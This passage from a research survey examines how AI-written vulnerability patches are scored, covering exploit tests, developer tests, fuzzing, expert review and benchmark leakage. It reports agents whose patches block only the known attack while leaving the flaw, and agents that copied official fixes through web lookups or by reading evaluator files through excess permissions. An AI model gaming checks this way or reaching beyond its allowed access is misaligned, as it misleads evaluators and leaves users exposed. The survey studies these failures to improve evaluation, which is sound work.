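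Patches that stop the attack but fail the functional tests have become rare, at least in Tran and colleagues' study. No system produced more than five in 169 tasks, and Codex produced one with each model.

Some of the remaining failures may be due to flawed tests. *ContraFix* reports that, on inspection, 26 of its system's 59 failed patches followed the same logic as the developers' fix and had failed for reasons unrelated to the repair. The people who built the system made that judgement, so it may be generous. But Tran and colleagues also had to exclude seven PatchEval tasks because the test files didn't compile with the vulnerable code. This could happen if a test calls a function that the developers added in their fix, and an equally good patch without that function would then fail. Some researchers now use PatchEval-Verified, a version with revised exploit tests, according to *Evaluating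 Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026).

BountyBench's published Patch scores have lagged behind the release of new models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reproduces figures from the benchmark's website as of December 2025, which still include the original scores of 90% for Codex CLI with o3 and 87.5% for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the highest recent score, passing 97.3% of the 300 C and C++ tasks in SEC-bench, which uses only an exploit test (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *PatchBench*). The agent had the attack input and the commands for checking its patch, so it could test its work before submitting it. On the paper's own benchmark, the same agent stopped the original attack in 97.2% of tasks, but only 59.2% of its patches also survived further attacks and kept the program working correctly.

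## Patches that stop the exploit but leave the flaw

On PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, many of Codex's patches stopped the known attack without properly repairing the program. A patch can do this by singling out the attack input, adding a check at the line that crashes, fixing only one of several faulty paths, or removing the feature.

### Four ways to a false pass

Patch B, which rejects only names of exactly 200 bytes, is the crudest example. More often, a check blocks the known attack and many similar ones but misses a variant. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where `..` means the parent directory, and the library would write that file outside the directory the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check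 that the file's full path started with the path of the chosen directory. In simplified form:

```java
if (!path.startsWith("/tmp/x/target")) reject();
```

This stops `../escape.txt`, which would be written to `/tmp/x/`. But a file named `../target_EVIL/f` resolves to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which also starts with `/tmp/x/target`, so the library still writes it. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the final slash in the comparison.

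A patch can also add a guard where the program crashes and leave the mistake that causes the crash. Shen and colleagues found this in an agent's patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language (CVE-2022-1276). One part of mruby compiles a program into simple instructions, and another part, the virtual machine, runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of assignment, two extra values count as arguments, so the compiler should have started packing at 13. It waited for 14:

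```c
/* compiler */
if (n == 14) pack(args);       /* the cause: should be 13 here */

/* virtual machine */
values = unpack(args[0]);      /* the crash: args[0] is not an array */
```

The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent made the virtual machine check that `args[0]` was an array before unpacking it. The agent's check stopped the known attack, which assigned a value to part of a string. But a similar assignment to part of an array still read out of bounds because it uses a different routine. And if the first argument happens to be an array, the check passes and the program silently uses that array's contents as the arguments.

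Sometimes the same mistake occurs in several places, and the patch fixes only the one that the attack uses:

```c
int parse_name(const char *data, unsigned char n)
{
    char buf[64];
    if (n > 64) return -1;      /* repaired */
    memcpy(buf, data, n);
    return handle_name(buf, n);
}

int parse_title(const char *data, unsigned char n)
{
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, data, n);       /* the same overflow */
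    return handle_title(buf, n);
}
```

An exploit test that sends only names will never reach `parse_title`. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* describes a real case in mongoose, a networking library. Agents patched the files named in the crash reports but missed a combined copy of the code that the reports didn't mention.

Finally, a patch can disable the feature that contains the flaw, as patch C does:

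```c
    return 0;                   /* nothing below this line runs */
    memcpy(buf, data, n);
```

The functional tests caught patch C, but they wouldn't catch the removal of an untested feature. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, the repair system Buttercup avoided an overflow by deleting the block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

Adding an incomplete check near the crash seems to be the most common of these. Shen and colleagues examined 81 Codex patches that stopped the known attack but failed their other checks, and 41 of them did this. PatchBench makes this mistake more likely because it includes only bugs whose cause lies outside the functions running when the program crashed. But Codex did the same on SEC-bench, which doesn't select bugs this way. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions running at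 the crash. For 64% of these tasks, Codex changed a function that was running at the crash and still passed the exploit test.

### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

A patch can also stop an attack by rejecting input that the program should accept. An example comes from PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. Its `range()` function lists the values from one endpoint to the other, so `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2 and 3, and `range('a', 'c')` gives a, b and c.

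PHP represents each type of value by a number: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string (text) and 7 for an array. If either argument had a type number of at least 6, `range()` used this test to find out whether the other was an ordinary number:

```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING) goto handle_numeric_inputs;
```

Two strings add up to 12, so a lower total means one argument is a number. But a decimal number and an array also add up to 12. Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])` as the call that exposes the bug: PHP skips the numeric code, tries to read 9.9 as text, and crashes. The call `range(9.9, '0')` also crashed, according to the title of a test the developers added with their fix. PHP must have counted the quoted digit as 7 here, because a total of 11 would have caused no problem.

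The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each argument:

```c
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

With this change, `range(9.9, '0')` reaches the numeric code, which converts the `'0'` to a number and counts down from 9.9 to 0.9.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this fix with one from an AI repair tool. The tool left the faulty sum unchanged and added a check, just before PHP reads the text, that raises an error if either argument isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's nearly 19,000 existing tests.

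The tool's patch breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call according to PHP's specification. An attacker can no longer use the call to crash PHP, but a website that relied on it would get an error. The exploit test can't detect this error because it only checks for a crash, whereas the developer's test compares the output with the ten numbers the call should return.

### How many patches fail the developer's test

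Le and colleagues measured how often patches stop the exploit but leave the flaw. They collected 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and included a bug only if its developers had added a meaningful test with their fix. Three Claude models each attempted every bug once, using the same harness. Le and colleagues ran the exploit test and the functional tests on each patch, then added the developer's test and ran the test suite again.

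| Model | Exploit test | Functional tests | Developer's test | Stopped the exploit but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the exploit failed the developer's test. The gap was widest in C and C++, where Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped 23 of 25 exploits but passed only 9 of the developers' tests.

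In Le and colleagues' results, the score on the developer's test rose by 17 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the score on the exploit test rose by 12.5. These gains don't support their claim that results improved much more slowly on the developer's test. The remaining failures support it better, since they fell by more than half on the exploit test and by less than a third on the developer's test. Either way, someone who saw only the 90.2% score on the exploit test would think the task was nearly solved.

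Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger experiment. Their benchmark, PVBench, contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects, including PHP, Python and the V8 JavaScript engine. They ran three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave every combination five attempts per vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the exploit and functional tests, 1,250 (42%) failed the developer's test.

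The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 28% of the 209, the systems produced patches that passed the first two tests, but none passed the developer's test. For another 31%, every patch that passed the first two tests also passed the developer's. Making more attempts and keeping whatever passes the exploit test would therefore leave more than a quarter of these vulnerabilities unfixed.

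A patch can also pass the developer's test and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues took all 1,702 patches that passed and compared them with the developers' own fixes. About 74% were equivalent, and another 16% worked but were slower or more roundabout. The other 10% used some ad hoc trick to get past a check, and Yu and colleagues classified them as incorrect.

### When the test rejects a good patch

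A patch that fails a developer's test may still have fixed the flaw, because such a test usually checks for one correct outcome when there may be others. For example, PVBench includes a test from libxml2, a library for reading XML files, that supplies a circular definition and checks for a particular error message. A patch that detected the circle but worded the message differently would fail. A Python test in the same benchmark requires a `TypeError`, so a patch that safely rejected the input with a `ValueError` would fail too.

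One study has measured how much overly strict tests can lower scores. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Poolside on fixing 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects. The security tests came from the projects' maintainers, with some adaptations. Five of them rejected valid fixes, according to a correction on 28 May 2026. With corrected tests, each model's success rate rose by 3–7 percentage points, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 50%. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences between the two companies' models became statistically significant.

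Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developers' tests they use may be "incomplete or overly narrow". They point out that they took these tests from the developers instead of writing their own, and left out bugs whose fixes came without meaningful tests. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch does what the maintainers intended, not as proof that it is correct.

This is a reasonable account of what a pass means, but it doesn't establish what a failure means. Even bugs chosen for their meaningful tests can have tests that are too narrow, so some of the 33 failed Opus 4.7 patches may be secure. Narrow tests probably don't explain most of the failures, though, because a correction as large as CVE-Bench's would close less than a quarter of the 29.5-point gap between Opus 4.7's two scores. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different bugs and tests.

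Le and colleagues also suggest treating the score on the developer's tests as a lower bound on the real quality of the patches. PVBench's results show that it may not be one, because bad patches can pass a test and good ones can fail it.

Developers' tests take little effort to use because they are already written. But they exist only for bugs that developers have already fixed and written a test for, so no one can use them to check a patch for a new vulnerability.

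### Fuzzing the patched program

Fuzzing can also generate more tests. It runs a program on a very large number of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. It would quickly expose patch B, because 190 of the 256 possible name lengths cause an overflow. A fuzzer that picked lengths at random would probably find one on the first or second try.

Meta's AutoPatchBench is a set of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzing. Each patch must compile and stop the original crash. AutoPatchBench then fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes.

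Fuzzing can miss a flaw that needs a very specific input. Suppose a program crashes only when four bytes have one exact value, which a random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. At 1,000 random inputs per second, a ten-minute run would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding the flaw. Real fuzzers do better because they track which inputs reach new parts of the program and concentrate on those, but ten minutes is still a short search. Fuzzing also looks only for crashes, so it would never reject Patch C, which leaves a function that does nothing and therefore can't overflow.

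AutoPatchBench therefore also compares the patched program with one that contains the developers' fix:

1. It finds a function that leads to both the code changed by the developers and the code changed by the model. This is necessary because the two patches may be in different places.
2. It runs both programs on the same inputs, which come from fuzzing.
3. It pauses each program after the patched code has finished and records the function arguments, return values and local variables.
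4. It repeats each input three times and ignores values that change between runs, since a random number or a memory address might differ for no important reason.
5. It rejects the patch if any of the remaining values differ between the two programs.

If patch A is the developers' fix, patch C would fail this comparison on a 5-byte name, because patch A returns the result of parsing the name and patch C returns 0.

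Meta tested several models on 113 of the easier bugs, whose causes each lay within a single function. It gave the most detail for Llama 4 Maverick:

| Stage | Patches remaining | Share of the 113 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles and stops the original crash | 73 | 65% |
| Survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 39% |
| Matches the developers' fix in the comparison | 12 | 11% |
| Accepted by security experts | 5 | 4% |

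The other models had similar results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate, for example, fell from 61.1% at the first stage to 5.3% after the comparison. These are old models, and Meta's simple repair system could rewrite only one of the functions running at the time of the crash. A current agent would do better, so the useful result is how many bad patches each check removed.

Experts reviewed all 44 patches that had survived fuzzing and rejected 39 of them. The comparison had already rejected 32 of those 39 and accepted all five good patches. It was a useful filter, but seven of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong. Five good patches are also too few to show that the comparison rarely rejects correct ones.

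Some mistakes come from the method itself. In several cases, the known attack never reached the point where the programs were supposed to pause, so there was nothing to compare. If both programs ran out of time, Meta counted them as behaving the same. The method also needs a correct fix to compare with, which limits it to bugs that have already been fixed.

### Attack variants and matching output

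PatchBench is similar to AutoPatchBench but compares the programs' final output instead of their internal values. Shen and colleagues point out that two equally good programs can reach the same result through different intermediate steps, so comparing internal values, as AutoPatchBench does, could reject a good patch.

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Because models may remember the original fix, Shen and colleagues moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. Almost none of the agents' patches on PatchBench closely resembled the developers' patches, compared with about a quarter on SEC-bench. They also prepared a reference fix for each task by hand, after finding that some commits labelled as security fixes didn't remove the cause of the vulnerability.

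They then ran ten minutes of targeted fuzzing on each vulnerable program, starting from the known attack and generating inputs that followed the same path through the code before branching off. They also ran ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing to explore the program more widely. Targeted fuzzing found a median of 33 new attacks per vulnerability, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing.

Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the version with the reference fix became attack variants, and inputs that crashed neither became tests of normal behaviour. A patch counted as a success only if it stopped every attack variant, produced the same output as the reference fix on the normal inputs, and passed the project's own tests. The table shows results for four of the eleven agents.

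| Agent | Stops the known attack | Stops all the attack variants | Preserves normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across the eleven agents, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the known attack and 45.3% passed every check. The extra checks also changed the ranking. GPT-5 was 18 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash on the known attack but finished slightly behind it overall.

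Much of the drop came from patches that changed normal behaviour. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, a loop could skip part of a model without updating its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces the library returned for the model.

Comparing output found errors that the other checks missed. Without it, the agents' average success rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this comparison. Shen and colleagues read all 18 and concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

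In a manual review, Shen and colleagues found that about 7% of the accepted patches from Codex, and a similar share from the competition system Atlantis, fixed only part of the vulnerability's cause. These patches were accepted because the generated inputs hadn't reached the affected code.

The fuzzing takes only 20 minutes per vulnerability, and the same inputs can test any number of patches. Preparing a reference fix by hand is harder to scale. A developer with a new vulnerability has no reference fix, but could compare the patched program with the vulnerable one on normal inputs. That would catch patch C, but it could also reject a good patch that deliberately changes the program's behaviour. In mruby, for example, the correct fix changes the results of some calls that never crashed.

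### Having a model attack the patch

P2Patch, the system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, looks for attack variants without a reference fix. One agent writes an attack that works on the vulnerable program, and another writes a patch that stops it. The first agent then attacks the patched program. If it succeeds, the second agent has to improve the patch, and this repeats for up to four rounds. At the end, P2Patch reruns all the attacks to check that fixing one hole hasn't reopened another.

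If an attack fails because of a broken build or a timeout, P2Patch records the run as inconclusive and gives the patch no credit for it.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped the original attack. These new attacks show that the patches were incomplete, though some may be close copies of old ones, because the system checked only that an attack worked and didn't repeat an earlier command.

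To test the patches independently, the researchers wrote 324 more attacks that the agents never saw. The official fixes stop all of them. Patches written in a single pass, with no attack to test against, stopped an average of 78.1% of the attacks per vulnerability, compared with 84.7% for P2Patch's patches. P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on 3, and the same on the other 81.

This process cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single pass. Its results also depend on how good the attacker is, so a patch that the attacker can't break may still be flawed. In two cases the attacker never produced a working attack, so P2Patch had nothing to patch against. In four others it was still finding new attacks when the last round ended.

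P2Patch can also expose mistakes in official fixes that a comparison with those fixes would miss. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one attack that seemed to work after the official fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. P2Patch's patches stopped 62.5% of the attacks that the official fixes had failed to stop.

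Other research suggests that official fixes are often faulty, though less often than this. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, cite an estimate that 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues were searching specifically for gaps, which may be why they found so many more. Whatever the true rate, if a model reproduced the 2016 fix for plexus-utils, comparing its patch with that fix would not reveal the flaw.

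### Expert review

An expert can work out why the program failed and judge whether the patch fixes the cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes this manual review as usually reliable but too labour-intensive for the number of vulnerabilities that now need fixing. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), DARPA's organisers checked the patches submitted to the AI Cyber Challenge by hand after the competition.

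*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* describes an experiment in which two agents, using a model from early 2025, tried to patch 63 vulnerabilities from the competition. Security experts then reviewed the patches that had compiled, stopped the known attack and passed the functional tests.

| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 |

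The experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's passing patches and 46% of MultiRetrieval's. Several rejected patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of repetitions, which leaves the underlying mistake in place. Another patch fixed a crash in an image library but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. A patch to systemd, which manages services on Linux, introduced a memory leak by removing a line that released memory.

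The review took one person-week for each agent, or about 45 minutes per patch assuming a 40-hour week. Running the model cost $120 for all of Claude Code's attempts and $222 for MultiRetrieval's, probably much less than the experts' time.

Sometimes reviewers can't tell whether a patch is correct, even with more time, because nobody has specified what the program should do. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches for ordinary bugs that had passed their original tests. A tool called PatchDiff found that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. Reviewers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

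Experts reject fewer patches if the repair system has already run stronger automatic checks. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which finished first and second in DARPA's competition, had 84% and 79% of their submitted patches accepted. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the two agents above, because each team submitted patches for a different set of vulnerabilities. The more accurate systems in the competition generally tested patches against several attacks, fuzzed them, or had a model review earlier failures. Another finalist, Shellphish, fuzzed each patch for five minutes before submitting it, and all its patches were correct. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* suggests that this result also reflects which vulnerabilities Shellphish happened to patch.

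## How the test setup changes the score

A patching score depends on the repair system a model runs in as well as on the model itself. In *SIExBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in six repair systems on 161 flaws that expose sensitive information, for example by writing a password to a log. The best and worst of the 18 results both came from Qwen3.5-Plus. It fixed 39.1% of the flaws when run in MopenHands, which let it explore the code and run tests, but only 9.9% when run in Magentless, which leads the model through a fixed series of steps.

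The three models had almost identical averages across the six harnesses, between 30.2% and 30.3%. The harnesses' averages ranged from 14.5% for Magentless to 35.0%, though the other five all averaged at least 29%. Since the models were about equally capable to begin with, these figures don't show that the harness generally matters more than the model. But when models are this close, the choice of harness can easily change which one ranks first. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first in OpenCode, Qwen3.5-Plus in MopenHands, and GPT-5.6 Luna in MSWE-agent.

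GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PatchBench also varied widely with the system it ran in. It solved 59.2% of the tasks in Codex and 58.2% in OpenHands, but 42.7% in Buttercup and 29.6% in RoboDuck, two systems built for DARPA's competition. Shen and colleagues blame most of the failures in Buttercup and RoboDuck on the systems themselves. RoboDuck can end a run when a patch doesn't apply, and in 23.5% of the tasks Buttercup couldn't find the relevant code and produced no patch.

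### Telling the model how to build and test the program

Le and colleagues measured the effect of single changes to the setup, keeping the same 112 bugs, model (Claude Sonnet 4.0) and harness (OpenCode). In one experiment, they ran the agent on every bug twice, once with the evaluator's scripts for building the project and running its functional tests in the prompt, and once without them, so that the agent had to work out the commands itself.

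| Language | Bugs | Exploit test, no instructions | Exploit test, instructions | Developer's test, no instructions | Developer's test, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

The instructions made a large difference only in C and C++. Go and Rust projects nearly all use the same standard commands, such as `go build` and `cargo test`, which a model can produce without being told. C and C++ projects use many different build tools, and an agent can't check its patch if it can't build the program.

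Le and colleagues ran each version once and attribute Go's drop of two bugs to noise. The gain in C and C++ is only five bugs, so part of it could be noise too.

They conclude that the instructions raised the score without improving the patches much, because results on the developer's test changed so little. The C and C++ results are weak support for this, because passes on both tests rose by about the same proportion, from 18 to 23 patches on the exploit test and from 7 to 9 on the developer's test.

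### Showing the model the attack

In another experiment, Le and colleagues gave the agent the attack itself. The Go attacks were short programs included in the prompt. For C and C++, the agent got the location of an attack file.

A readable attack can reveal a lot about a flaw. An attack on `parse_name` written as a program would contain a call like `parse_name(data, 200)`, which identifies both the function and the bad length. If the attack is instead a file containing a 200-byte message, it shows only that something in the file crashes the program.

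In Go, the share of patches that passed the exploit test, which checks that the attack no longer works, rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, a gain of 16 patches. The share that passed the developer's test, which checks that the code does what the developers intended, rose from 41.9% to 48.4%, a gain of only 4. This is evidence that a change to the setup can raise the score more than it improves the patches.

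In C and C++, the attack file changed neither result. Le and colleagues attribute this to the file's format, but the agent had already stopped 23 of the 25 attacks without seeing them, so there was little room for improvement. Its prompt also included a crash report showing where the program had failed. Le and colleagues treat these attacks as unreadable, but the paper's inventory lists only 10 of the 25 as binary files, with another 10 as text and 5 as C programs. The experiment therefore shows that a readable attack helped in Go, but it gives little evidence of how useful a binary one would be.

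### How a published fix can leak into the test

Most benchmarks use old vulnerabilities, whose fixes are public, and an agent that finds the fix can copy it. Le and colleagues describe three ways this happened in their own runs:

- An agent with web access looked up the faulty function and retrieved the developers' fix before it had edited anything.
- An agent with the project's full version history found how the developers had fixed a related bug and followed the same pattern.
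- An agent with too many permissions read the files meant for the evaluator, which included the official fix, and produced an identical patch.

A programmer would also check the version history, so the agent in the second case behaved sensibly. But its score doesn't show whether it could have worked out the fix on its own.

An agent with a command line can download web pages even when its web search tool is turned off, so Le and colleagues cut off the container's internet access. They also delete the project's history and keep the evaluator's files where the agent can't read them.

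Restricting network access can still leave a model able to search the web. Zhang and colleagues blocked all traffic in SIExBench except requests to the company providing the model, but one provider offered web search on its own servers. Codex with Qwen3.5-Plus fixed 58 flaws with that search off and 64 with it on, one more than the best of the 18 combinations of model and system. Some of that difference may be chance, since a model's results vary from run to run.

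### Good patches that the setup marks as failures

Other faults lower the score. Before running a command, Claude Code used a second, smaller model to check whether the command was safe. Le and colleagues' system couldn't reach that model, so each request hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. Le and colleagues normally allowed half an hour for a run, which 15 such delays would use up. There was no sign of the problem in the agent's log, and they found it only by examining the raw traffic to the models.

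An evaluator can't tell from a count of timeouts, like DeepSeek-R1's on PatchEval, whether the model or the test setup was too slow. An evaluator who missed a slow setup would conclude that the model was bad at repairing large projects, which need the most commands.

A correct fix can also receive a failing score because the agent wrote a test. In Fiber, a web framework for Go, the agent fixed the flaw correctly and then expanded an existing test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the evaluator tried to add the developers' version, it conflicted with the agent's edits, and the harness recorded a failure without running the test. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding the developers' changes.

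Zhang and colleagues found a different problem in 57 of SIExBench's 161 tasks, where the developers' tests required exactly the same output as the official fix. One test required three asterisks in place of a password and would have rejected four. After they rewrote these tests to check only whether the secret was still visible, the average share of tasks with fixes that passed rose from 29.1% to 36.0%.

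According to Le and colleagues, each fault they studied could appear in between about 5% (excessive permissions) and 32% (colliding tests) of cases in a complete run. These figures include cases where the fault didn't change the result, such as a collision when the patch was wrong anyway. But testing more bugs wouldn't average these errors out, because leaks raise the scores of agents that search for fixes and collisions lower the scores of agents that write tests.

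### Thirteen benchmarks and datasets

Le and colleagues then looked for the same weaknesses in 13 widely used benchmarks and datasets. Five are used with agents, five were designed for older repair tools, and three, including BigVul, are collections of vulnerability records that include no way to run the code.

Six of the ten test setups with runnable code leave the project's full version history in place: SEC-bench, Multi-SWE-bench, ARVO, ExtractFix, Vul4C and VJBench. None of the 13 setups blocks internet access at the network level or controls the format in which the agent sees an attack. Of the five used with agents, PatchAgent is the best controlled because it gives the model only three tools and no command line. However, one of those tools reads from a copy of the code that still contains the history.

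The survey shows that these weaknesses are common, but not how often agents have taken advantage of them. Researchers can remove the history or block the network before using one of these benchmarks, but readers can't assume they did unless the paper reports it.

### Fixes the model may remember

Even without internet access, a model may reproduce a fix from its training data. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, compared 15 real Java vulnerabilities from Vul4J with 41 artificial variants of them. An earlier project had made the variants by altering the repaired code with a language model and keeping only the roughly 4% of alterations that failed the exploit tests in the same way as the original flaw.

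One of the real flaws let an attacker reach restricted directories by putting `..` in a web address. In simplified form, the fix and its variant look like this:

```java
if (hasDots(newUrl)) reject();   /* the developers' fix */
if (hasDots(name)) reject();     /* the artificial variant */
```

The variant checks the name of a parameter instead of the finished address, so the attack works again.

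Garg and Degiovanni gave 14 models one attempt at each flaw and showed them only the vulnerable function. A patch succeeded if it compiled and passed the exploit tests. The models are now old, and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Real flaws fixed (of 15) | Variants fixed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7B | 7 (47%) | 7 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 6 (40%) | 8 (20%) |
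| GPT-4 | 6 (40%) | 3 (7%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 (33%) | 2 (5%) |
| At least one of the 14 models | 8 (53%) | 10 (24%) |

All 14 models did worse on the variants. Garg and Degiovanni take this as a sign that the models can't generalise well beyond flaws they have encountered before. In one of their examples, the models do seem to have relied on memory, because every model reproduced exactly the two lines the developers had changed to fix a flaw in an encryption library. But those lines switched to a standard, safer form of encryption, which a model could also have learned from general security advice.

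The gap between real flaws and variants is weaker evidence than it appears, because some flaws have many more variants than others. Two of the 15 flaws account for 17 of the variants, and no model fixed any of those 17. Among the other 13 flaws, the models fixed between 6 and 8 of the real flaws (46–62%) and 10 of the 24 variants (42%), so the difference may be small.

The variants may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. They already contain something that looks like a security check, which could lead a model to judge the code safe. But each variant is only a small edit away from the published fix, so a model that had memorized the fix could have used it on the variants too. The experiment can't separate these effects.

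Shen and colleagues looked for memorised fixes by measuring how closely models' patches resembled the developers' own. On SEC-bench, three models produced a near match in 8–13% of tasks when working alone and in 22–28% when working as agents. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix. But SEC-bench ships with the full version history, so an agent could have read the fix there unless someone removed the history. Some patches will also match without any copying, since a missing length check may have only one obvious repair.

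Researchers can check directly for overlap between the test set and a model's training data if that data is public. Li and colleagues did this for StarCoder, the open model behind VulKey, and found 13 of their 435 test functions in its training data. VulKey had repaired only 2 of the 13, too few to affect its score much. Most companies don't publish their training data, so *BenchChecker* (2026) proposes an indirect method. The method tests whether a model was probably trained on a given project, then checks whether the fix was in that project's code before the model's training cutoff.

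### Testing only on newer flaws

The simplest way to rule out memory is to use flaws that became public after the model's training. SecureMind did this for detection. In SIExBench, 105 flaws date from before the latest training cutoff of the three models and 56 from after it. The systems fixed 29.5% of the older flaws and 31.6% of the newer ones, so memory doesn't seem to have helped them much. The newer flaws could have been easier to fix, though, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still have remembered individual fixes.

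Hu, Ahir and colleagues also found no significant difference when they repeated part of their study of models' reasoning with CVEs collected after training.

The main drawback of testing only on flaws newer than a model's training cutoff is that few remain. When *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) restricted a test to reproducible Java vulnerabilities fixed after the release of GPT-4o mini, only five qualified. Of the 500 tasks in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), 21 use vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Newer models also have later cutoffs, so a set of recent flaws soon becomes too old for this kind of test.

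*JavaVulBench* (2026) keeps vulnerabilities published before each model's training cutoff but labels them "risky", and labels later ones "clean". Readers can then compare a model's score on the clean vulnerabilities with its score on all of them. However, the labels are based on CVE dates, and developers sometimes publish a fix before the CVE, so a model may have seen the fix for a supposedly clean vulnerability.

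For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer code, which supplies far more tasks. Almost none of the patches matched the original fixes, but this doesn't prove that moving the flaws removed the effect of memory. They had also chosen harder bugs, and an agent that fails to find a bug's cause won't match its fix.

Le and colleagues used the same model and bugs in both versions of each comparison, so memorization can't explain the effects of build instructions or readable attacks. An agent with web access can look up a fix published yesterday, so using new bugs doesn't prevent leaks.

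### When passing patches become training data

Developers increasingly train new models on the recorded work of agents that passed a benchmark, so a wrong score can distort training as well as mislead readers. Training on a run that passed by copying a published fix rewards the model for searching instead of working out the cause. If a good patch fails because the agent's test conflicted with the project's own test, training can discourage the model from writing tests.

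The same applies to patches that pass because the checks are weak. A model rewarded for patch B would learn to block the known attack and leave the overflow in place. Such examples could be common, because about a third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the exploit failed the developer's test. Le and colleagues argue that training would amplify these errors because they consistently reward the same behaviour. This is plausible, but they did not train a model to measure the effect.

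### What a report needs to disclose

Le and colleagues propose a checklist for anyone publishing a patching score. Together with the evidence on harnesses and memorised fixes, it suggests that a reader needs to know:

- the model and harness, with their versions and the limits on time, cost and attempts
- the exact prompt, including any build instructions or hints about the flaw
- whether the model saw the attack, and in what form
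- the agent's tools and network access, including any web search on the provider's servers
- where the source code came from, and whether it still included the version history
- which checks a patch had to pass, and whether the developers' own fix passed them
- how many failures came from timeouts, test collisions or other faults in the setup
- how many of the fixes were public before the model's training cutoff, with a separate score for the rest

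## Combining the checks into one number

Once the checks have run, each patch has several results, and most studies reduce them to a single score. They use four rules:

- **All must pass:** a patch succeeds only if it passes every check.
- **Weighted average:** each check is worth a share of the marks, so a patch can get partial credit.
- **Best of several attempts:** the model writes several patches for the same vulnerability and gets credit if any of them succeeds.
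- **Majority vote:** the study or repair system goes with whatever most of the checks, judges or attempts agree on.

The table applies the first two rules to the four patches for `parse_name`, with equal weight for compilation, the functional tests and the exploit test.

| Patch | Compiles | Functional tests | Exploit test | All must pass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rejects any length above 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | success | 1 |
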